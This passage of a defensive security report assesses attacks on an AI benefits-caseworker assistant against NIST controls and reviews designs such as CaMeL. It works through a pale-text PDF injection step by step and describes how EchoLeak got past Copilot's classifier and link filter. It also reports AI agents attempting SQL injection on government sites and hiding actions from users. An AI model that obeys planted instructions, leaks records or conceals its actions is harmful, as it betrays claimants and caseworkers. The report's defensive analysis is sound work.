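Only caseworkers can question the assistant directly, so jailbreaks are a smaller problem here than for a public chatbot. PL-4 requires staff to sign rules of behaviour before they get access, and AC-2(12) requires the agency to monitor accounts on sensitive systems for unusual use. SA-11(5) requires the developer of a sensitive system to do penetration testing within limits the agency sets, and the office can ask for the tests to include jailbreak attempts. If the office opens the assistant to the public, the signed rules will no longer help.

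### Extraction of prompts and training data

The model can repeat anything in its context window. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of system prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. That result is old, and current models may do better, but the office should still assume that a determined user can read the system prompt, and should keep passwords, access keys and other secrets out of it.

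Han's sample system prompt tells an assistant twice never to reveal its full knowledge base. Such an instruction may deter casual attempts, but it is only more text in the model's input. Software can compare each answer with the prompt and block close matches, although nobody has shown this defence to be rigorous, and a translated copy would probably get through. Access controls AC-3 and AC-6 protect retrieved documents better. If the search program returns only pages and records that the caseworker may see, extraction reveals nothing the caseworker could not already access.

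Training data can leak even when it is not in the context window, because models memorise some of it. Vassilev and colleagues report that certain models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, sometimes attributing them to the wrong person. That figure is old, and larger models are more prone to exact recall. An attacker who already knows part of a record can also extract more of the rest.

An attacker may need only to learn that a record was in the training data. For a model fine-tuned on disability claims, that alone would reveal that someone had made a claim. In the simplest version of this attack, called membership inference, the attacker calculates how surprising the model finds a record of $n$ tokens,

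$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and guesses that the record was in the training data if $L$ falls below a threshold. The calculation needs the model's probabilities, so a service that returns only text makes it harder.

The best protection is not to fine-tune on case records at all. If the office must, it can ask for differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. For two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, a training method $M$ must satisfy

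$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

for every set of possible results $S$. A small $\varepsilon$ gives strong protection. The 2020 US census used 19.61, for which $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 330 million, so the formal guarantee was very loose, although actual privacy may have been much better. A vendor's promise of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of $\varepsilon$. The office can also have someone plant invented records in the training data and then try to extract them.

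The closest existing control is AU-13, under which an agency monitors public sites for its own leaked information. This monitoring detects a leak only after the harm has occurred.

### Theft of model weights

An attacker can steal a model by copying the file that holds its weights, which is ordinary data theft. If an agency runs a model on its own servers, AC-3, SC-7 and SC-28 protect that file like any other. The benefits office doesn't hold the file, so it depends on the vendor to protect it.

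The other route is through queries. A model produces its scores for the next token by multiplying an internal vector $h$, with $d$ entries, by a matrix $W$:

$$z = Wh.$$

The vocabulary is usually far larger than $d$, so all the score vectors $z$ lie in a space of only $d$ dimensions. Someone who collects enough of these vectors can work out $d$ and then much of $W$. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers obtained both from commercial models in this way, up to certain symmetries. $W$ is only one layer of the model. Attackers can also train their own model to imitate the answers.

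The vendor bears most of the commercial loss. The office's concern is that someone with the weights can develop white-box attacks in private before sending the first email. An agency that chooses a model with public weights accepts this risk from the start, though it gains control over when the model changes. AC-2(12) might catch an account that sends an unusual number of queries, but not one that sends them slowly.

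### Exhaustion of the computing budget

A short message can make a model do a great deal of work. Vassilev and colleagues describe injected instructions that make a model perform a long or looping task before it answers. They cite proofs of concept without success rates, but the extra computation such an attack could cause is easy to estimate.

An agent rereads its context window at every step. If the window starts with $c$ tokens and each step adds $a$, then $k$ steps process

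$$kc + \frac{a\,k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. Say the benefits assistant starts with 6,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per step and normally finishes in three steps, for a total of 24,000. An email that kept it going for 50 steps would use 2.75 million, as much as 115 normal messages. Eighteen such emails would more than double the day's bill, unless the vendor charges less for text that the model rereads.

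SC-5 requires protection against denial of service, and its enhancements for sensitive systems include managing capacity and monitoring resources. VITA's guidance mentions quotas. Eighteen emails would not trigger defences against floods of traffic, so the office needs to limit steps, tokens and spending per message. These limits will not stop an injected instruction that tells the model it may no longer use the search tool, which disables part of the service while using almost no resources.

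### Sorting the attacks

In the table below, "covered" means that at least one control addresses how the attack works. An assessor still has to check that the office has implemented that control. Control numbers refer to version 9.1 unless the table mentions SEC530.

| Attack | Controls that help | What gets past them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious program in an attachment | SI-3, SI-8 | Programs that scanners do not yet recognise | Covered |
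| Database commands hidden in a form or tool call | SI-10; SI-10(6) in SEC530 | Inputs that the agency does not check | Covered |
| Flood of network traffic | SC-5, SC-7 | Very large floods | Covered |
| Break-in to copy files from the agency's servers | AC-3, AC-6, SC-7, SC-28 | Copies that the vendor holds | Covered |
| Tampering with the system prompt or policy pages | AC-3, SC-28; SI-7 in SEC530 | Changes by authorised staff; pages that were already false on approval | In part |
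| Jailbreak by a caseworker | PL-4, AC-2(12), AC-6, SA-11(5) | Forbidden text that needs no extra access | In part |
| Extraction of the system prompt or retrieved passages | AC-3, AC-6 | Anything already in the context window | In part |
| Extraction of training data | AU-13 | Leaks that nobody publishes | In part |
| Copying a model through queries | AC-2(12) | Slow querying, or querying from many accounts | In part |
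| Exhaustion of the computing budget | SC-5 | A few very costly messages | In part |
| Harmful tool calls by a manipulated model | AC-3(9), AC-6, SC-7 | Harm within the assistant's permitted access | In part |
| Prompt injection itself | None; SI-3, SI-8 and SI-10 let ordinary text through | Any planted instruction in a valid message | Missed |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor in the vendor's model | None specific; VITA marks SA-12 and, in SEC530, the whole supply-chain family as not applicable | Hidden behaviour that ordinary tests do not trigger | Missed |

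## Prompt injection and why input validation does not stop it

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in text the model reads. The name dates from 2022. The Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit that advises state and local governments, traces research on the problem to 2013, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026).

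An injection is direct if the attacker types it to the model, and indirect if it arrives in something the model reads on another person's behalf. Only caseworkers can attempt direct injection on the benefits assistant. For example, a caseworker might type a fake notice from an administrator that lifts the limits on whose records the assistant may open. This overlaps with jailbreaking, except that the caseworker wants an action rather than forbidden text. The office knows who its caseworkers are, but anyone with an email address can attempt indirect injection.

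### From an attachment to a tool call

Suppose an applicant emails a PDF of payslips, and one page also contains a paragraph in very pale type. In ordinary English, it describes a task for the assistant: look up a particular household and include its details in the reply. The attack then goes like this:

1. The mail gateway scans the PDF, finds no program in it and delivers it.
2. A caseworker asks the assistant to summarise the application and send an acknowledgement.
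3. The office's software extracts the text of the PDF and places it in the context window, after the system prompt and the caseworker's request. Extraction discards colour, so the pale paragraph now looks like the rest of the document.
4. The model computes its next tokens from everything in the window. Because of the planted paragraph, a tool call that looks up the other household becomes much more likely.
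5. The software receives a correctly formatted request from an account that may open case records. It opens the record and adds the contents to the window.
6. The model produces a second tool call, which emails the household's details to the applicant, and then a normal-looking summary for the caseworker.

The applicant never logged in and had no right to trigger either tool call. The caseworker did have that right, and the assistant was working with the caseworker's permissions. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its privileges for someone who lacks them.

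### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Many security staff will recognise the pattern from SQL injection, the kind of attack that SI-10 is meant to prevent. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In a typical attack, someone types an SQL command into the surname field of a web form, and the database runs it.

The cure is a parameterised query, in which the database works out what the command $q$ means before the program fills in the surname $v$:

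$$\text{result} = \mathrm{run}(\mathrm{parse}(q),\, v).$$

The parsing step does not involve $v$, so no surname can change the command. A language model has no separate parsing step, so its output $y$ depends on the office's instructions $q$ and the applicant's document $v$ together:

$$y \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid q \,\Vert\, v),$$

where $\Vert$ means that one text follows the other.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against confusing prompt injection with SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes that many people with web security experience assume the two attacks are alike and so choose the wrong defences. Training and markers can only impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible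 that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

In its SI-10 guidance, VITA recommends screening inputs before they reach an interpreter. This is sound advice for the assistant's database. For the model, the office would need a test that separates hostile instructions from legitimate text, but letters to a benefits office are full of legitimate instructions. A claimant may ask the office to send a copy of the file to a daughter or a lawyer, and the caseworker needs to see that request. The same sentence is an attack if it comes from a stranger and concerns somebody else's file. The request's validity depends on the sender's authority, which no check on the wording can establish.

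At the Virginia Information Technologies Agency's June 2025 briefing for state security officers, Dan Han suggested simpler checks: stripping out special characters and executable code, rejecting unexpected languages and limiting prompt length. These measures are easy to add and would stop some encoded attacks. But an attack written as a short paragraph of plain English would pass all of them, and a language filter would also turn away claimants who do not write in English. As Han noted, SQL injection uses a finite set of characters and commands, whereas prompt injection can use anything a person could write.

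Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still. David C specifically warns about this technique because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A vendor's offer to "stop" prompt injection deserves the same suspicion.

SI-10(6) in SEC530 requires an agency to prevent injections of untrusted data, but an office whose model reads outside email can't truthfully report that it does. The office could state in its security plan that it has implemented SI-10(6) for its databases only, and list prompt injection among the residual risks that the authorising official must accept. A strict assessor might also want a security exception, so it would be sensible to ask VITA before the assessment whether one is needed.

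### The same attachment under SI-3, SI-8 and SI-4

VITA's guidance on SI-3 mentions malicious code hidden in compressed files, unusual encodings and pictures. The guidance doesn't help against a prompt injection written in pale text in a PDF, even if it is read to include such text, because a scanner that uncovers the text still finds no program.

SI-8 concerns unsolicited messages, and the office asked for the payslips.

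SI-4 looks more promising. VITA's guidance on monitoring traffic lists "the unauthorized exporting of information" among the activities to watch for, which describes the sixth step of the attack. But the email looks like any other reply to an applicant, so a monitoring tool would need a way to determine whose details belong in it.

Some injections cause harm without sending any data out. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which a planted email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. In a benefits office, the missing message might be an appeal against a refused claim. Traffic monitoring would not help, because the harm is that a caseworker does not read the appeal.

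### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented attack of this kind on a widely used office product. Researchers at Aim Security developed it in January 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on an employee's email, files and messages. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public sources but did not reproduce it.

The attack began with an email to an employee. Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect injected instructions, but the researchers worded the email as a business request to its human reader, and the classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the model followed the email's instructions. It copied sensitive details from the documents into the web address of an image and included the image in its answer.

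Microsoft also had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The employee's software then tried to load the image automatically, as chat programs usually do, which meant sending the image's address, with the data in it, to the attacker's server. The software accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, so the researchers routed the image through it. The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The email also told Copilot not to mention it.

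Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, Aim Security published the details in June, and Microsoft reported no known use against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that an attack was possible in a product that thousands of businesses used, but not that anyone lost data.

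Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. That claim needs qualifying, because researchers carried out the attack and a similar flaw had already been found in the same product. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It also let an email make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, but the user had to click the link. EchoLeak was new because it needed no click, so the user had no chance to prevent the leak.

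Reddy and Gujral also match each step of the attack to controls in NIST's catalogue. For the hostile email they list SI-10, SI-8 and SI-4. These are reasonable categories for the problem, but a Virginia agency could have implemented all three as VITA wrote them and still have been vulnerable, because the email was well-formed and looked like normal business. Microsoft's classifier was in effect a more ambitious form of input validation than SI-10 requires, and it failed against one careful rewording. For the later steps, Reddy and Gujral list controls for least privilege, information flow, boundaries and audit records.

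The rules on patches and alerts also gave customers nothing to do. Between January and May 2025 there was no public advisory to act on under SI-5, and customers did not have to install the eventual fix under SI-2, so an agency's patching record would have made no difference to its exposure.

### Later incidents and government systems

ShadowLeak, a flaw that researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, allowed data to be stolen without crossing the organisation's network. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail account. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included data from them. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request could leave from there without appearing in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. OpenAI had fixed the flaw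 by early August, and there is no public evidence of victims.

The benefits office runs its own mail gateway, so it would have a copy of any email the assistant sent. If it turned on a web-browsing tool hosted by the model's vendor, it would not have a similar record of that tool's traffic. SI-4 would then cover only the part of the traffic that the office can see, unless the contract gives it access to the vendor's logs.

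Injected text can also persist and spread. Help Net Security describes Morris II, an experimental worm that entered an email assistant's retrieval store through a message. The assistant then wrote emails that contained private information and a copy of the malicious text. In the GeminiJack case, the instructions sat in shared documents and calendar entries until an employee's search retrieved them. The benefits office's case notes have a similar weakness because caseworkers paste claimants' own words into them.

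In a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Yet confirmed prompt injections against government assistants seem to be rare in public reports. In the incidents that made news in 2026, the AI system was the attacker. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* covers research by the non-profit Transluce, which found that AI agents had attempted SQL injection against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada, probably while looking for data to answer someone's question. Both attempts failed. SI-10 is the right control for these attacks because their targets were ordinary websites.

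In October 2026 Najyb Al Maskari, who is responsible for the cybersecurity of more than 50 government entities in Abu Dhabi, warned that attackers could get AI agents to carry out tasks "as if they were authorised". Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026) quotes his warning but describes no case where this happened. The shortage of public cases is only weak evidence of safety, because an agency may never notice an injection that still gives the user a normal-looking answer.

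### How often injection succeeds

The largest body of evidence comes from public competitions. The company Gray Swan AI held one in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, with $171,800 in prizes. Each agent had simulated tools and a set of rules, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke a particular rule. In one example, a user got an AI medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records.

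Attackers broke every model on every type of behaviour. On average, direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%. The difference was greatest for forbidden actions, where direct attacks succeeded in 4.2% of sessions and indirect attacks in 36.8%. An agency that tests its assistant only by typing hostile questions would therefore miss most of the danger. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6, a later model, also resisted direct attacks better than attacks through tools and outside content.

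Dziemian and colleagues describe a later Gray Swan competition that covered only indirect injection. Attackers had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers were still finding attacks that worked when the competition ended.

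Zou and colleagues divided successes by sessions, while Dziemian and colleagues divided them by attempts, so the fall from 27.1% to single figures should not be read as a year's progress. Dividing by attempts in both cases gives about 3.4% for the first competition and 3.2% for the second. Even these rates are not directly comparable, because the first includes direct attacks and the second required concealment.

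The conditions of the second competition mostly favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation before writing their injection and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A claimant knows much less about the benefits assistant, but could build up an attack over several emails in the same correspondence, whereas each attack in the competition had to work within a single turn.

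Progress is easier to see when testers run the same attacks against successive models. Zou and colleagues turned the 2025 competition into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. At the time, a single attempt broke a model on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and ten attempts broke most models on nearly all of them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of later tests on this benchmark, reports a single-attempt success rate of about 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% for Claude Mythos Preview.

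Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for indirect injection. The table shows results Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
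| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, since models of the same generation differ by a factor of ten in their resistance to attack. General ability is a poor guide to that choice, because in both competitions a model's score on a difficult science test was only weakly related to its resistance.

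Newer models have improved further. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, resistance to indirect injection rises from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to direct attacks is 99.99%. OpenAI used the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train the model and to run these tests, so a different attacker might do better. OpenAI has also retired two older sets of tests because recent models pass nearly all of them. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on the external benchmark.

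An official who receives one of these figures should ask whether it describes the model alone or the vendor's complete product. VentureBeat reports both figures for Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, taken from Anthropic's May 2026 system card. Attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. The benefits office rents a model and supplies its own software, so it may not get those safeguards, and the higher figure could apply.

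Figures from different tests also can't be combined to show a trend. In an earlier Anthropic test, the company's browser agent with the older Opus 4.5 failed only 8.0% of the time without safeguards. Opus 4.8 had almost certainly not become four times as easy to fool. A harder test is a much more likely explanation for its higher failure rate.

### Whether better training will solve the problem

Optimists point to these falling rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. But OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and David C reached much the same conclusion that month.

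The zero does not prove that the model is immune to prompt injection. Opus 4.8 had already scored zero across 129 environments, with safeguards on and step-by-step reasoning off, yet it still failed 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, but real attackers do not choose scenarios at random.

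Supporters of the pessimistic argument sometimes overstate it. The lack of a boundary between instructions and data means that nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, but it does not set a minimum failure rate. Training has already greatly reduced that rate without such a boundary, and may well reduce it further.

The two sides partly mean different things by a solution. Parameterised queries solve SQL injection in the sense that no input can carry out the attack, including inputs nobody has thought of. Training makes a model resist attacks like those its developers have collected or generated, but nobody knows how many other attacks would still work. The second competition gives some reason to expect more of them. A single template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attacks that broke Opus 4.5 also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on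 each of the other models. An attacker who finds a new weakness in one model can therefore expect to reuse it on others, at least until the vendors train against it.

The benefits office would need to plan for successful injections even at a very low success rate. Suppose that 20 of its 2,000 daily messages contain an injection, and that each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The office should then expect about one success every 25 days. Most real attempts would probably be cruder than the benchmark's, so successes would be less frequent, but one skilled attacker with a new method could succeed within an afternoon.

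How much that matters depends on what the assistant can do. David C recommends assessing the impact as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If the assistant can open every case in the state and email any address, the office has to decide whether it could accept a stranger having both powers every 25 days. That risk would be much easier to accept if the assistant could open only the applicant's own file and reply only to the applicant.

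## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Since some injections will succeed, a designer should first decide what a manipulated model can still do. David C advises concentrating on using ordinary software to limit the system's actions, rather than just trying to keep hostile text away from the model. Such limits hold however an attacker words the email, whereas a filter or a tired caseworker will let some attacks through. The benefits office should start by removing capabilities it can do without. It can then separate the planning of actions from the reading of letters, ask caseworkers to confirm a small number of actions, and add filters last.

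### Removing capabilities

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick test of a design. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as human approval. A new session starts with an empty context window.

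The benefits assistant currently has all three. For an email assistant, Meta suggests reading mail only from trusted senders, withholding private data, or restricting where mail can go. The office can't choose who writes to it, but it can withhold private data for part of the work, since a session that sorts the day's mail by subject needs no case records. For replies, it has to restrict where mail can go.

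The simplest way to limit what a manipulated model can do is to give it fewer choices. When a caseworker opens a case, the software fixes the case number for that session, and the look-up tool returns only that case. The email tool has no recipient field, because the software fills in the claimant's address from the case record. The model must also be unable to edit contact details, or an attacker could have it change the address first and then wait for the reply.

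Designers often give an assistant the same rights as its user, but those rights are too broad here. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers this option for a booking assistant. Limiting the assistant to its user's rights stops a malicious user from reading other people's calendars, but the assistant can still follow instructions hidden in a hotel's description. A caseworker may be entitled to open hundreds of cases, and an assistant with the same rights could still be tricked into misusing them, which is the confused deputy problem.

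David C passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If $U$ is the set of things the caseworker may do, and $R_i$ is what the author of the $i$-th text in the context window may do, then the session's permissions are

$$P = U \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_n.$$

When a claimant's email is in the context window, the assistant could read that claimant's case and reply to the claimant. But a household's file might contain information the claimant has no right to see, such as a former partner's new address or a note about suspected fraud, so the look-up tool should leave out those fields whenever the session can send email.

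Data can also leak through web addresses. The EchoLeak attack, for example, hid data in the address of an image. The travel assistant in Meta's example visits only addresses returned by trusted sources, and none that it has built itself. The benefits assistant hardly needs the web, so the office can display its answers as plain text, without images or live links. If the office keeps a list of approved sites, it should check that none of them forwards requests elsewhere.

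Beurer-Kellner et al. advise against treating an assistant's mail to a user's colleagues as safe, because a manipulated assistant could ask a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert.

These limits prevent the assistant from doing some useful work, such as checking whether two households are claiming for the same address, asking an employer to confirm wages or copying a letter to a claimant's lawyer. Caseworkers can do these jobs by hand, or in a separate session that contains no text from outside. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could read the web first, then lose its outward channel before it opens internal records. The software has to make that change irreversible for the rest of the session, because hostile text may still be in the context window.

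Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst consequences of injection, but acknowledges that it does not prevent misinformation. An assistant confined to one case can still give the caseworker a lower income figure than the payslips show.

### Patterns that separate planning from reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In 2025, they doubted that a general-purpose agent could reliably meet this requirement with the current kind of language model, so each of their six design patterns gives up some flexibility. In the table, LLM stands for large language model.

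| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in the benefits office | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Turning a caseworker's question into a standard record search | Nothing through the records, which the model does not read |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Summarising an application and acknowledging it | Change what the acknowledgement says |
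| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Finding the appeals in the day's mail | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; a quarantined model reads outside text and stores its answer where the planner cannot read it | Copying an employer's name from a payslip into a form | Change the stored answer |
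| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models | Longer jobs with several conditions | Change values that the program uses |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | A public chatbot about benefit rules | Influence the search that the request produced |

Map-reduce would suit the office's inbox well. A separate model reads each letter and can answer only "appeal" or "not an appeal", so one letter cannot affect another. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, by contrast, a planted email made an assistant hide a different message about a deadline. A claimant could still get a routine question marked as an appeal, but could do that just as easily by calling it an appeal.

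The office would need one of the planning patterns for replies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little by committing to its actions in advance, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what an outsider wrote. A planted instruction could still affect the contents of the reply, for example by making the model hide sensitive details in a draft using invisible characters.

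### How CaMeL works

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich turned the code-then-execute pattern into a working system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main parts. There are two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the planner's program. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to check an application and email the applicant a list of missing documents:

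1. The planner receives the caseworker's request and descriptions of the tools, but no letters, records or tool results. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches the application, gets a list of missing documents and emails the list to the applicant.
2. The interpreter starts the program, fetches the application and stores it as a variable.
3. The program passes the application to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns the list of missing documents in a format that the program specifies.
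4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

The pale paragraph in the payslips reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the list, but the program has no line that opens another household's record, and the paragraph can't prompt the planner to add one because the planner never receives it.

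The labels deal with a different problem. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice with an attacker's bank account on it. An agent that follows the correct plan will pay the wrong person, even if the invoice contains no instructions at all. Labels let a policy catch this. If the program computes a value $y$ from values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$\text{sources}(y) = \bigcup_i \text{sources}(x_i), \qquad \text{readers}(y) = \bigcap_i \text{readers}(x_i).$$

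A policy can block any payment to an account number that came even partly from an email. It can also block a message unless the recipient is allowed to read it.

This might let the office restore one of the jobs it gave up. A caseworker could ask the assistant to compare two households at the same address and write to one of them, and the interpreter would block any email that drew on the other household's record. But labels spread to everything computed from a record, so if the quarantined model reads both files and writes a harmless reply, the interpreter will block that too.

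Labels of this kind fit AC-4, the NIST control that governs how information flows within and between systems. The security plan should list the policies, since an assessor learns little from knowing only that an office uses CaMeL.

### What the separation achieves and costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on tasks such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings. In each test, a main agent delegated parts of the task to specialised agents. Attacks succeeded on an average of 12.9% of attacked tasks without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent.

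The results behind this average differ widely between models. CaMeL reduced the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than the model itself. The main reason to use CaMeL with a recent model is therefore that it protects against added steps even when nobody has anticipated the attack.

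All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The main agent's program fetched the data, had it summarised and put the summary into a request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so it added an email to an outside address, even though each agent was running CaMeL correctly. A modified version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and no attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. If the benefits office has one agent for case records and another for mail, it needs the same separation between them.

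These experiments used no label policies, so they measure only the effect of keeping the planner away from untrusted text. Even without them, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, and multi-CaMeL increased that loss by less than a point.

Most failures happened because the planner had to plan every step before seeing any data. If a payslip is unreadable, an ordinary agent can look for another one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that possibility. In addition, when a specialised agent could not find records for the requested dates, it sometimes returned records for nearby dates, and the main program used them without detecting the mismatch. A benefits office could then assess a claim on the wrong month's wages.

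Strict labels can block even more legitimate work. Girrens and Wang built a similar system, SPA, which labels every value for confidentiality and trustworthiness and rejects any plan that breaks the rules. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the labels cut attack success to zero but reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. SPA's integrity checks rejected many ordinary tasks because they require an agent to act on outside information. CaMeL's policies are more flexible because developers write one for each tool, but a mistake in any of them can let an attack through.

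The office should therefore use such a system for jobs with predictable steps, such as acknowledging an application. It would be a poor choice for a request like "do what this letter asks", where the untrusted letter determines the steps.

### What CaMeL leaves open and its successors

CaMeL assumes the caseworker's request is honest, so it doesn't protect against a malicious employee. It also leaves an attacker some influence over which part of a program runs, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls branch steering. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which an agency might want for an old case system that other software can't connect to. The planner wrote instructions for closing cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advertisement got the agent to click through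 to an attacker's site. They tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but attacks got past both defences.

In the benefits office, a program might open an appeal if a letter asks for one and otherwise file the letter away. A sentence planted in the letter could cause the wrong choice. The designer can limit the harm by making every branch tolerable, for example by keeping each letter in a caseworker's queue whichever branch runs.

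A program's choices can also reveal private data. Suppose it sends one standard email if a claimant is under investigation and another if not. The recipient can tell which case applies, even though neither text contains anything secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that labels which follow data but ignore such choices are not enough for every program. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap. Refused tool calls can also leak information if an attacker sees their arguments. Showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless, so the office's error messages should leave out the arguments.

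Several successors from 2026 address particular weaknesses:

- CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any tool runs. The office could require that, on every possible path, a caseworker has approved an email before the assistant sends it. If the checker finds a path that breaks this rule, it returns the path to the planner for repair. It treats loops cautiously and so may reject some safe programs.
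- SPA protects information that an agent stores and uses later. The planner sees only a description of each stored item, and the item keeps its original label. This would suit the office's case notes, which can contain claimants' own words.
- COBRA is a later system for agents that operate a screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that it completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the system that Foerster and colleagues built.

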